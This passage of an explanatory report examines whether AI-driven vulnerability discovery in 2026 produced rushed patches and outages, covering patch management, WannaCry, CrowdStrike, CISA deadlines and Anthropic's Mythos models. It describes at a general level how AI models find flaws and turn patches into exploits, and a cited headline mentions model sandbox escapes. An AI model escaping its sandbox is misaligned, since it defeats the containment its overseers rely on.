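# AI-found software flaws, rushed fixes and outages: the patch velocity argument

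## How a software flaw becomes an installed fix

The patch velocity argument is an explanation for the outages that hit Microsoft, US air traffic control, banks, Apple and the National Security Agency in November 2026. AI now finds software flaws faster than organizations can test the fixes, so organizations install fixes early, and some of those fixes break working systems.

Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, made a version of the patch velocity argument to Reuters in *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026). He said that emergency fixes reach core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change parts on which everything else depends. The argument combines the claims that rushed patching raises the risk of outages in general, that it caused these outages, and that outages will stay frequent. The first could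 be true without the second, and the second without the third. Former security officials made the first claim in DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026), warning that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make the software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability. A patch, or fix, is a change to software that removes a vulnerability or another fault. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw that someone has found but that remains unfixed on a given system. Patch velocity is how fast an organization installs fixes once they exist, so it affects only the last part of the exposure window.

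### From discovery to release

An open-source library is code that anyone may read and reuse. A handful of maintainers may look after a library that thousands of companies have built into their products. When a researcher or an AI model notices that a certain input makes the library crash, somebody has to reproduce the crash, decide whether an attacker could use it and judge how bad that would be. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models and uses them to search open-source code for flaws, has engaged six outside security firms for this work.

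If the flaw is real, the finder reports it privately. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the maintainers get time to issue a fix before the finder publishes any details. By industry convention, the finder publishes them 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for finding flaws in critical software.

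The maintainers write the fix. For a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, this took two weeks on average as of May 2026. The average presumably covers only the flaws already fixed, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then, so the typical wait was probably longer. Many maintainers are unpaid, and Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, says that volunteers do most of the security repair in the JavaScript world. The OpenJS Foundation, which looks after many JavaScript projects, stopped all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give the volunteers a rest. September was still its record month for published flaws. Elsewhere, programmes that collected flaw reports have closed because of the workload. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, names the one run by curl, a widely used tool for transferring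 data.

Writing a fix and releasing it are separate steps. In February 2026, a contributor to a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) looked for the fix for a flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. The fix was in the public code, where anyone could read it, but customers who rely on official releases could not install it because the latest release was from September 2025 and did not include it.

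The release usually comes with a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, though some maintainers ship fixes without one. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that the catalogue had gained 100,000 entries in 2026, and that 1,363 of those flaws were known exploited vulnerabilities, meaning that someone had recorded real attacks on them. That is a little over 1%, and much of the pressure to hurry comes from not knowing in advance which flaws will be attacked.

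### Why a release raises the danger

Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to learn what the maintainers repaired. Every machine still running the old version has the flaw. If only the finder and the maintainers knew about the flaw beforehand, the risk during the exposure window may be small for months and then jump on the day the fix comes out.

AI has made this comparison easier. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay from a venture capital firm, quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, as writing that AI "makes it cheaper" to turn a fix or a public notice into a working exploit. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has found an AI framework built to analyse released fixes and produce attacks from them.

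Time to exploit is the interval from a fix's release to the first known attack on the flaw. It is negative when the attack comes first. In October 2026, word of two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of websites, leaked early. Ezra and Zhang report attempts to attack Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out, so even organizations that installed it immediately did so half a day after those attempts.

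### Testing, rollout and reversal

One group does the work up to the release, but each customer then has to install the fix itself. Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard description of this process. The customer's security and technology staff decide how urgent the fix is, schedule it, download it, check that nobody has tampered with it and test it. They then distribute and install it, restart whatever needs restarting, confirm that the fix has taken effect and keep checking that it stays in place, because restoring an old backup, for example, can remove it.

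Rushing a fix causes harm when it cuts testing short, because programs depend on each other. Itzchakov's examples of software that other programs depend on were kernels (the core of an operating system), runtimes (the layer in which other programs execute) and network components. Suppose a fix makes an encryption library stricter about the messages it accepts. Forty programs on a company's servers use that library, and thirty-nine still work after the fix. The other is an old payroll system that has always sent slightly malformed messages, and it can no longer reach the bank. The fix is correct, and the library's maintainers could not have known about the payroll system. Only the company could have found the problem, by trying the fix on a copy of its own systems.

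Souppaya and Scarfone warn that installing a fix can also inadvertently change existing security settings, creating a new vulnerability while removing another. Many fixes take effect only after a restart, which can cause problems when programs must start in a certain order. An application that starts before the database it depends on may fail, even if all the software involved is sound.

Testing occupies skilled staff and can still miss problems. Fixes are also delayed for other reasons. A company may allow restarts only during one maintenance period a month, or may need to update another program first. A manufacturer of safety-critical equipment may forbid its customers to install any change it has not certified. Postponing a fix also makes the next emergency worse, because a new fix often requires the earlier ones, and a company that skipped them has to install them all at once.

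Souppaya and Scarfone describe a trade-off that they do not resolve. Installing fixes faster gives attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption, and more testing does the reverse. To ease this trade-off, they suggest a staged rollout, in which an organization installs a change on a few machines first and on the rest only if those keep working. A routine fix might, for example, spend a few days with technical staff and then a few weeks with volunteers from across the organization. In an emergency, the trial on the first machines might last between a few minutes and a few hours, with everyone else following within hours or days. A trial that short catches a fix that crashes a machine as soon as it is installed, but not a fault that appears only when the monthly accounts run.

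If the fix fails, the staff remove it, go back to the previous version or restore the machine from a backup. Any of these brings the flaw back, so the staff also need to protect the machine temporarily, for example by cutting it off from the rest of the network.

The change failure rate is the share of changes to running systems that cause a fault needing repair or reversal. Haste could raise that rate, but making more changes would produce more outages even if the rate stayed constant. If one change in fifty fails, a company that makes 100 changes a month has two failures on average, and a company that makes 1,000 has twenty. Better testing can lower the rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of changes.

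The best-known figures on how long customers take to patch come from the telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of data breaches. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the 2026 study found that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch a known exploited vulnerability, up from 32 the year before, and that the median number they had to patch rose from 11 to 16. When Souppaya and Scarfone wrote, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which keeps the official list of such vulnerabilities, gave US federal agencies two weeks to patch them.

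### Patch, upgrade, configuration change, hardening

Organizations change their systems for many reasons besides closing security holes. A security patch replaces faulty code to remove a vulnerability. A routine upgrade moves software or equipment to a newer version, usually for features, capacity or continued support from the supplier, and may include security fixes. A configuration change alters a setting, such as which traffic a router forwards or which accounts may log in, without changing the code. Hardening changes settings, access and software to make a system harder to attack, for instance by switching off a feature that nobody seems to use. Much hardening consists of configuration changes, distinguished from others by this purpose.

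Different kinds of changes can take a service down, and the outage looks the same to the people locked out. An upgrade can be incompatible with older equipment. A mistyped routing rule can cut off an office. Removing a feature that seemed unused may disrupt an important user who relied on it.

Everyday and official language both blur these differences. Souppaya and Scarfone define patching as applying a change that corrects security problems, corrects functional problems or adds new capabilities, which covers nearly every software update. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) summarizes officials in November as speaking of "routine maintenance and patching". *Tech outages are "gentle" compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026) quotes the intelligence director that month on "maintenance and technical changes". The operators' own explanations,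 collected in *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026), included a network upgrade, a router and a software release. None of these descriptions establishes whether a security flaw was involved. The patch velocity argument applies only to outages caused by a change that someone made, or hurried, to fix such a flaw. A network upgrade that had been scheduled for a year and then went wrong is an ordinary accident, of a kind that happened long before AI could find flaws.

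### Where AI saves time

Anthropic publishes running totals for its search for flaws in open-source code, and they show where the work piles up. The May figures below come from its update and from a message in the Openwall (2026) archive that quotes the company's dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
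| Fix released | 97 | 629 |

In a little over five months, the models added almost 15,000 candidate flaws and maintainers released 532 fixes. Not every candidate is a real flaw, though the outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they had reviewed. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and under its disclosure policy it aims to pace reports to what maintainers can handle. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The number of fixes grew more than sixfold, proportionally faster than the number of candidates, but the programme was only weeks old in May and there had been little time for fixes to appear.

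VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, 15 more than in September. That increase probably greatly understates the repair work. The dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time of an earlier VulnCheck post, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and its total has since risen by about 200 while the ledger has barely changed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that the figures omit fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make in their own products. VulnCheck makes a stronger point about the work of checking reports, including those that turn out to be wrong. Of 34 published reports that curl received from an Anthropic scanning service,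 its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all minor.

AI can speed up the writing of fixes when whoever finds the flaw also owns the code. Companies used one Anthropic product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the pace to companies fixing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers. But when suppliers fix flaws faster, their customers receive more fixes. By May, a release from the security supplier Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

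Customers had little capacity to absorb more fixes. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes the records that the security firm Qualys supplied for Verizon's study, which count each copy of a known exploited flaw on a machine once. The number of copies grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median time from detecting a copy to closing it held steady at nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is much longer, probably because clearing a flaw completely means fixing the slowest machines too. After four weeks, 35% of copies were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. Verizon suggested that this may be close to the limit for any process that depends on human review, maintenance periods and approvals. Qualys sells automated patching and so has a commercial interest in that interpretation, but the records show the slowdown regardless. Verizon's data end in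 October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), five months before Project Glasswing began.

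## 2002 to 2025: patch at once or test first?

Administrators were arguing about rushed fixes long before AI models could find flaws. In 2002 the standard advice was to install security patches "immediately", according to *When should one apply security patches?*, an article on the Linux news site LWN. The article added that this advice ignores the chance that the patch itself is broken. *Patch as Patch Can* (Fisher, 2002) described administrators facing a weekly flood of patches, with hundreds or thousands of machines to check each time.

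Part of the disagreement came from how employers measure staff. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, pointed out in slides from 2005 that organizations rate their technology staff on uptime and their security staff on break-ins, so a patch that breaks something counts against the technology staff and a late one against the security staff.

### The 2002 estimate

Shostack had also tried to put numbers on the question as a co-author of *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002). The paper followed Code Red and Nimda, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that spread so fast that some analysts doubted whether anyone could patch in time. It compares two risks. Nobody knows at first whether a new patch is any good, but that risk shrinks as more people install it without trouble. Meanwhile, the risk of leaving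 the flaw open grows as attack tools spread. The best time to install is as soon as the expected cost of a bad patch no longer exceeds the expected cost of a break-in.

To estimate the risk of a bad patch, they checked 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 to see whether the supplier had later revised or withdrawn its fix. No patch existed for 24 entries. Of the 112 patches for the remaining entries, suppliers left 92 unchanged and revised or withdrew 20 (18%). Shostack later rounded this to about one in six. Suppliers issued 19 replacement patches, three of which were also faulty and had to be replaced.

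Users had found half of the bad patches by about day 18. The slowest discovery took 500 days, and a few such cases raised the average to 64. On the day of release, 20 of the 112 patches were bad. By day 18, users had found ten of them, which left ten bad patches among the 102 with no known problems. By this rough calculation, an administrator had to wait 18 days to cut the chance of installing a bad patch from 18% to about 10%.

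The risk of attack was much harder to estimate. An earlier study of reported incidents, by Browne and colleagues, had shown attacks peaking long after the patch came out, a sign that most sites patched late. But the study could not be used to calculate the probability of an attack, because many victims never reported one and the number of vulnerable machines was huge. The Honeynet Project had put deliberately vulnerable computers online and found that an old, unpatched Linux machine could be compromised in as little as a few days. But a public server that hosts controversial political pages is a more likely target than a company machine behind a firewall. Beattie and colleagues therefore modelled the risk of attack as rising over time and left each site to work out its own figure.

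Few sites could do that, so the paper also includes a shortcut. The curve of problems resolved over time bends at about ten days after release and again at about thirty, and an administrator can patch at either point. Those two numbers were derived without any data on attackers, so they don't depend on how quickly exploits appear.

The advice to wait was for organizations that could not test everything themselves. Under the model, patching immediately was the better choice for a site with a very high risk of attack and plenty of staff for testing. Beattie and colleagues admitted in a footnote that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it, because somebody has to install a bad patch before others can hear about it.

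The 18% is evidence that rushing can do harm, but it is not a change failure rate. It is the share of patches that a supplier revised, and a revised patch may have worked well on most machines. One Microsoft patch did no harm for four months, until a large update to Windows 2000 came out and installing the patch would disable much of that update. The researchers counted the patch as bad for the whole six months before Microsoft revised it. When several suppliers had patched the same flaw, they recorded the patch with the latest revision, which makes patches look worse than they were. They may also have missed some reissued patches, which would have the opposite effect. They acknowledged that, with only 20 bad patches, the bends at ten and thirty days could be due to chance.

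In 2004, Shostack wrote on a security mailing list that the group would have been happy to embarrass suppliers over shoddy patches. He added that administrators remember bad patches and forget good ones. Anyone who judges the danger of patching from remembered outages will therefore tend to overestimate it.

### WannaCry, May 2017

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded money to unlock them, hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. One victim was the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, traced what happened there in its *Investigation* (2017).

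WannaCry used a flaw in Windows file sharing. Once inside a network, it could spread between computers without anyone opening an attachment, and organizations with large Windows networks suffered most. Microsoft had released a fix in March. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, to install it.

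Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the fix. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching, though it released a patch immediately after the attack. Some of these were MRI scanners with Windows XP built in. Hospitals relied on the manufacturers to update them, and the manufacturers' support was often poor, but hospitals could have isolated the scanners from the rest of the network.

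WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of England's 236 trusts and infected 595 GP practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without being infected, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Some went back to pen and paper. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at around 19,494. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. NHS organizations reported no cases of harm to patients and paid no ransom, but the service had not calculated what the disruption cost. A security researcher limited the damage that evening by triggering a kill switch, which stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

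WannaCry is a weaker argument for patching at once than it seems, because health service trusts had time to test the fix first. A trust that started counting at the first alert and followed the longer of the two waiting times from 2002 would have installed the fix by 16 April, almost four weeks before the attack. But the health service had no assurance that trusts would patch at all. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had acted on the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

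Many organizations patched quickly once the WannaCry attack began. By the evening of 14 May, two days later, 3,486 GP practices, or 44%, had installed the necessary patches. The National Audit Office noted that trusts could have kept WannaCry out, whether or not they had patched, by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly. Changing the firewall configuration would have given them more time to patch.

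### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Seven years later, a security product caused the damage. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches a company's computers for signs of attack. Attackers change their methods faster than CrowdStrike can release new versions of the program, so the company also sends out small data files that describe what to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed computers running Falcon.

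In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of description, for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition had 21 fields, but the code that filled them in supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for about five months, because every file of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read that value. CrowdStrike's tests missed the problem because they used files with the same wildcard.

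On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a particular value in the 21st field. Its checking tool passed the file because the tool was also written to expect 21 values. On customers' computers, the Falcon program tried to read a 21st value that was not there, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, so the whole machine crashed too.

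CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone instead of trying it on a few machines first. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. It disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organizations. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days later. The failure affected roughly 40 times as many machines as WannaCry, but the comparison is crude because a crashed computer still has its data and a computer locked by ransomware may not.

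The CrowdStrike case supports the patch velocity argument only indirectly. It resembles a rushed patch in that the company sent a security change everywhere at once, into software that runs at the core of the operating system. But the file did not fix a vulnerability, and CrowdStrike does not describe staff skipping tests to meet a deadline. The tests ran but did not cover the condition that caused the crash.

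Customers had little chance to catch the fault. They received these files separately from new versions of Falcon, and CrowdStrike gave them more control over where and when the files arrived only after the failure. It also then introduced a staged rollout, with a pause after each group of machines to check for problems. A staged rollout would very probably have limited the damage in July, because the fault appeared almost at once, the next time Windows notified Falcon of an exchange between programs.

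An organization could therefore have followed the lessons of both disasters. A month of testing would still have left hospitals protected against WannaCry, and a short trial on a few computers would have revealed the fault in the CrowdStrike file. The choice between speed and testing becomes hard when attackers need only a day or two to exploit a flaw and the problems with a bad fix take weeks to appear, which was not the case in 2017 or 2024.

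### How fast organizations patched before 2026

By the time of the CrowdStrike failure, attackers often needed only a day or two. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) compares how quickly attackers exploit flaws with how quickly organizations fix them, using the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It gives separate figures for 17 flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects an organization's network to the internet. A summary of the report by the security company GreyNoise (2025) also gives the overall share of flaws that were fixed.

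| | All known exploited vulnerabilities | 17 edge-device flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 54% |
| Median time to a full fix | 38 days | 32 days |
| Median time from CVE publication to CISA's list | 5 days | 0 days |

The last row approximates how quickly attackers began using a flaw on a large scale. Verizon reasoned that a flaw on CISA's list has probably done damage already, so the true interval may be shorter. Nine of the 17 edge-device flaws were on the list by the day their CVE was published. Organizations prioritized these flaws but still took about a month to fix them. About 30% of the edge-device flaws stayed completely open.

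A month may understate how long patching takes. Scott Caveza of the security firm Tenable, which contributed data on the same 17 flaws, put the average time to patch them at 209 days, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon's DBIR Reveals 34% Jump in Vulnerability Exploitation*. Much of the difference is probably because the slowest organizations raise an average more than they raise a median.

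The table also shows that median patching time probably rose about half as much as IT Brew reported. IT Brew gave a rise from 32 days to 43, but the 32 days was the figure for edge devices in Verizon's 2025 report. The figure for the whole list was 38.

Organizations still patched more slowly in 2025. In the Qualys records that Abbasi describes, they had cleared known exploited flaws faster in 2023 than in 2022, and faster again in 2024, before falling back to about the 2023 level. In 2025 they patched 63.7 million copies of these flaws before CISA had listed them, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of copies grew by 78%, so the share patched in advance fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

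Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 20% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. Customers were already falling behind on patching before the surge in AI-found flaws during 2026.

### The first federal deadlines

By then, the US government had spent a decade setting its own agencies deadlines for fixing flaws. Before 2015, agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix a flaw, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021). In May 2015, CISA's predecessor ordered them to fix critical flaws within 30 days. The order applied to flaws that government scans had found on systems reachable from the internet. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies did not always meet this new requirement, but that such directives had often strengthened security.

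Agencies got faster, but so did attackers, and the number of new flaws catalogued each year climbed from 6,487 in 2015 to 17,305 in 2018. In 2019, CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced the first order. It cut the deadline for critical flaws to 15 days and added a 30-day deadline for flaws rated "high", one step below critical.

Both orders set deadlines by severity, meaning how bad an attack through the flaw could be. By 2020 that no longer narrowed the work down much. Researchers and suppliers catalogued 18,358 new flaws that year, of which 10,342, about 28 a day, were rated critical or high. Severity was also a poor guide to which flaws attackers would use. Many critical flaws are so awkward to use that nobody has ever recorded an attack through them. In 2021, attackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers by combining four flaws, none of which was rated critical.

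In November 2021 CISA's *BOD 22-01* changed the criterion. It created the list of known exploited vulnerabilities, initially 290 entries long, and told agencies to deal with those first. They had two weeks for each flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. Jericho (2021), a security blogger, thought the directive largely followed guidance many companies already used, but found the six-month allowance for older flaws odd. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that the deadlines have since tightened, to as little as three days for the most dangerous flaws under a 2026 directive.

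CISA makes some allowance for bad patches by removing a flaw from the list if the supplier's fix causes an unforeseen problem worse than the flaw. It puts the flaw back once the supplier has fixed the problem. It grants no waivers to agencies that find a patch hard to install. An agency that cannot fix a machine in time has to take it off the network or isolate it, which protects the data but may interrupt the service, as a failed patch would.

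### What practitioners believed by 2025

The case for CISA's approach was that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all catalogued flaws, but had used those quickly. They used 42% of them on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. The waiting times from 2002 were too long for these flaws, since an administrator who held off for ten days would be exposed to most of the attacks. Administrators could spend a few weeks testing patches for the other 96% with little risk.

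Practitioners concluded that they should patch the few exploited flaws quickly and test the rest first. The 2022 federal patching guide had similarly separated emergency fixes from routine ones. GreyNoise advised customers to set priorities by observed attacks rather than severity alone, but warned that attackers also return to old flaws defenders no longer worry about. GreyNoise sells data on such attacks, so the advice suits its business, but it matched CISA's advice.

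A flaw joins the list only after attackers have used it, so the first victims get no warning, and the rule's two-week deadline comes too late for many later victims. Abbasi found that the organizations with the best records tried to predict which flaws attackers would choose and patched them days or weeks ahead, without waiting for the list. Verizon recommended that organizations unable to patch fast enough ("believe us, you really can't") keep vulnerable machines off the open internet. It conceded that this doesn't help with edge devices, which must face the internet to do their job.

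Still, the emergencies were few enough to handle one at a time. Even at 2025's median of 16 known exploited vulnerabilities, a security team could stop other work about every three weeks to rush out a fix, and put all other patches through normal testing.

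## 2026: AI multiplies the flaws that need fixing

Rushing out a few emergency fixes and testing the rest depended on the number of new flaws staying fairly steady, but the monthly number of new CVE entries more than tripled between January and October 2026. The use of AI to find flaws probably accounts for most of the increase, though nobody can measure its share directly.

### How an AI model finds a flaw

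For years, the main automated method was fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. AI models work more like a human reviewer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use them. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and suggests a possible flaw, for example that the program trusts a length supplied by the sender without checking it. It then runs the program to test the idea, adding logging if the result is unclear, and revises its guess. Finally, it reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it.

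Large programs have too many files to search equally, so the model first scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins or data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, so that they don't all find the same flaw. At the end, another copy reads each report and discards flaws that are real but would affect almost nobody.

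Running the program matters because a language model can convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist. This check is most reliable for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it, because a standard tool detects them as they happen. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, sent 112 reports of this kind to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all were correct. A login check that admits the wrong person doesn't cause a crash, so confirming that kind of flaw takes more judgement.

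By reading the code, Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, that random testing had missed for 16 years. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that they have written whole papers about it. The program used a particular number to mean "empty", and an extremely unusual video could push an ordinary counter up to that number and crash it. Real videos never bring the counter close to that number, and Carlini and colleagues considered the flaw hard to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found other flaws too. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems.

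Other defenders have built similar systems. At Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, three AI agents first describe how the software fits together. More agents then look for flaws, each specializing in one class of attack, and another group tries to disprove their findings. An agent that took no part in the earlier work checks the surviving reports against the source code before the system submits them.

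Some systems also draft the fix. Clauday's *Anthropic Open-Sources the Harness Behind Its Bug-Hunting Agent* describes a published version of Anthropic's process that ends with a patch. The model can rerun the input that revealed the flaw and check whether the patched program handles it correctly. That test gives little evidence about whether the patch will break other companies' software. For example, a model working on an encryption library has no access to an old payroll system that depends on the library's former behaviour.

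### April: Mythos Preview and access for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to find or exploit flaws, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill at doing so to broader improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. When they asked the previous model, Opus 4.6, to build working exploits for flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

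A model that can repair software this well can also attack it, so Anthropic limited access to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing. Forrester's *Project Glasswing Shows That AI Will Break The Vulnerability Management Playbook* counts 11 other companies at the launch, including Amazon Web Services and Apple. Anthropic also committed more than $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to a press article on longform.social.

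The aim was to give defenders a head start before comparable models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they had with fuzzing, but warned that the transition could be "tumultuous". Attackers also used fuzzing at first, and it now protects many open-source projects. At the launch, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

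The head start was short by at least one measure. By September, Anthropic had reported that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. The open-weight model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. This result doesn't show that attackers were using the open-weight model, but access controls on Mythos Preview could no longer keep that level of skill from them.

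Anthropic widened defenders' access in October, merging Project Glasswing with another programme and creating three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). In November it released Mythos 5.2, which it described as better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Meanwhile, Anthropic's own search had led it to report flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May and 680 by 2 November. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the usual outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Skipping the check removed one delay but left maintainers to weed out any mistakes.

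### PHP2Shell, October

On 21 October the cloud security company Wiz disclosed PHP2Shell, apparently the PHP case that Ezra and Zhang describe, in which attack attempts began 12 hours before the fix came out. Every PHP program on a server depends on the PHP runtime, so a company had to try all those programs to test the fix properly, while attackers needed only one vulnerable server. PHP2Shell illustrates the patch velocity argument better than CrowdStrike's 2024 failure does, because the urgency came from a software flaw and the fix changed something that many other programs needed.

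### Microsoft's record updates

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. It released nearly 1,000 in September 2026, then a record, and more than 1,400 in October, according to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. A year earlier, it had averaged around 100 a month. The October release contained more fixes than Microsoft had issued in all of 2020, its previous record year, when the security firm Tenable counted 1,261.

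Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that Microsoft fixed another 1,093 flaws in November, which took the total for the year past 5,100. About two-thirds of those fixes came in the three autumn releases. In the first half of the year, gregkh, the account of the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, listed only 843 CVE entries for Microsoft, or about 140 a month. Microsoft credits AI for the volume. The timing fits, since a partner that gained access to Mythos Preview in April would have needed some months to search its code, check the results and write fixes.

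Two comparisons with 2025 circulated widely after the November outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures of about 1,400 fixes in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a version of the Reuters article, reports that the security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 fixes in November, nearly 20 times as many as the year before.

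| Monthly release | Fixes in 2025 | Fixes in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, Wall Street Journal | about 170 | about 1,400 | 8 times |
| November, Qualys | about 60 (implied by the ratio) | over 1,200 | nearly 20 times |
| November, Ullrich and Childs | 80 | about 1,090 | 14 times |

Microsoft released fewer fixes in November than in October, even though the ratio in the first two rows more than doubled. The ratio rose because October 2025 had been a heavy month for fixes and November 2025 a light one.

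The third row shows how much the totals depend on who counted them. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for November 2025* (Ullrich, 2025) counted 80 fixes, while Qualys's ratio implies about 60 for that month. For November 2026, *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) counted about 1,090 new CVEs, and *Microsoft Fixes 1235 Security Vulnerabilities And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Nair, 2026) counted 1,235. Childs included only entries that were new that day, which may explain part of the difference. He also wrote that October and November each exceeded every previous year's total, but his November count is below Tenable's total for 2020. With any of these counts, the increase over a typical month in 2025 is roughly tenfold or more.

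Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes into cumulative monthly updates, so an administrator doesn't install 1,093 separate patches. A larger bundle still changes more code at once, which gives a company more to test, but it may not fail more often.

Microsoft rated 63 of the November 2026 flaws critical, compared with five of the 80 that Ullrich counted a year earlier. The number of critical flaws therefore grew more than twelvefold, while their share of the total stayed at about 6%. The number of flaws that attackers were already using when the fixes came out was one in each of November 2025, October 2026 and November 2026.

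Childs warned against taking this as a sign that attacks had become rarer. He thinks AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting new flaws in software whose source code is secret. If he is right, most of the danger from Microsoft's flaws comes after Patch Tuesday and is not reflected in that day's count.

Other suppliers had seen sharp increases months before. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by mid-May, published flaws were up 563% on the year before for Google's Chrome browser, 181% for VMware and 157% for Mozilla. Mythos Preview had been available to a few partners for only five weeks by then, so it cannot explain most of those increases. If AI was responsible, other models and tools must have found many of the flaws.

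### 100,000 catalogue entries, 1,363 recorded as exploited

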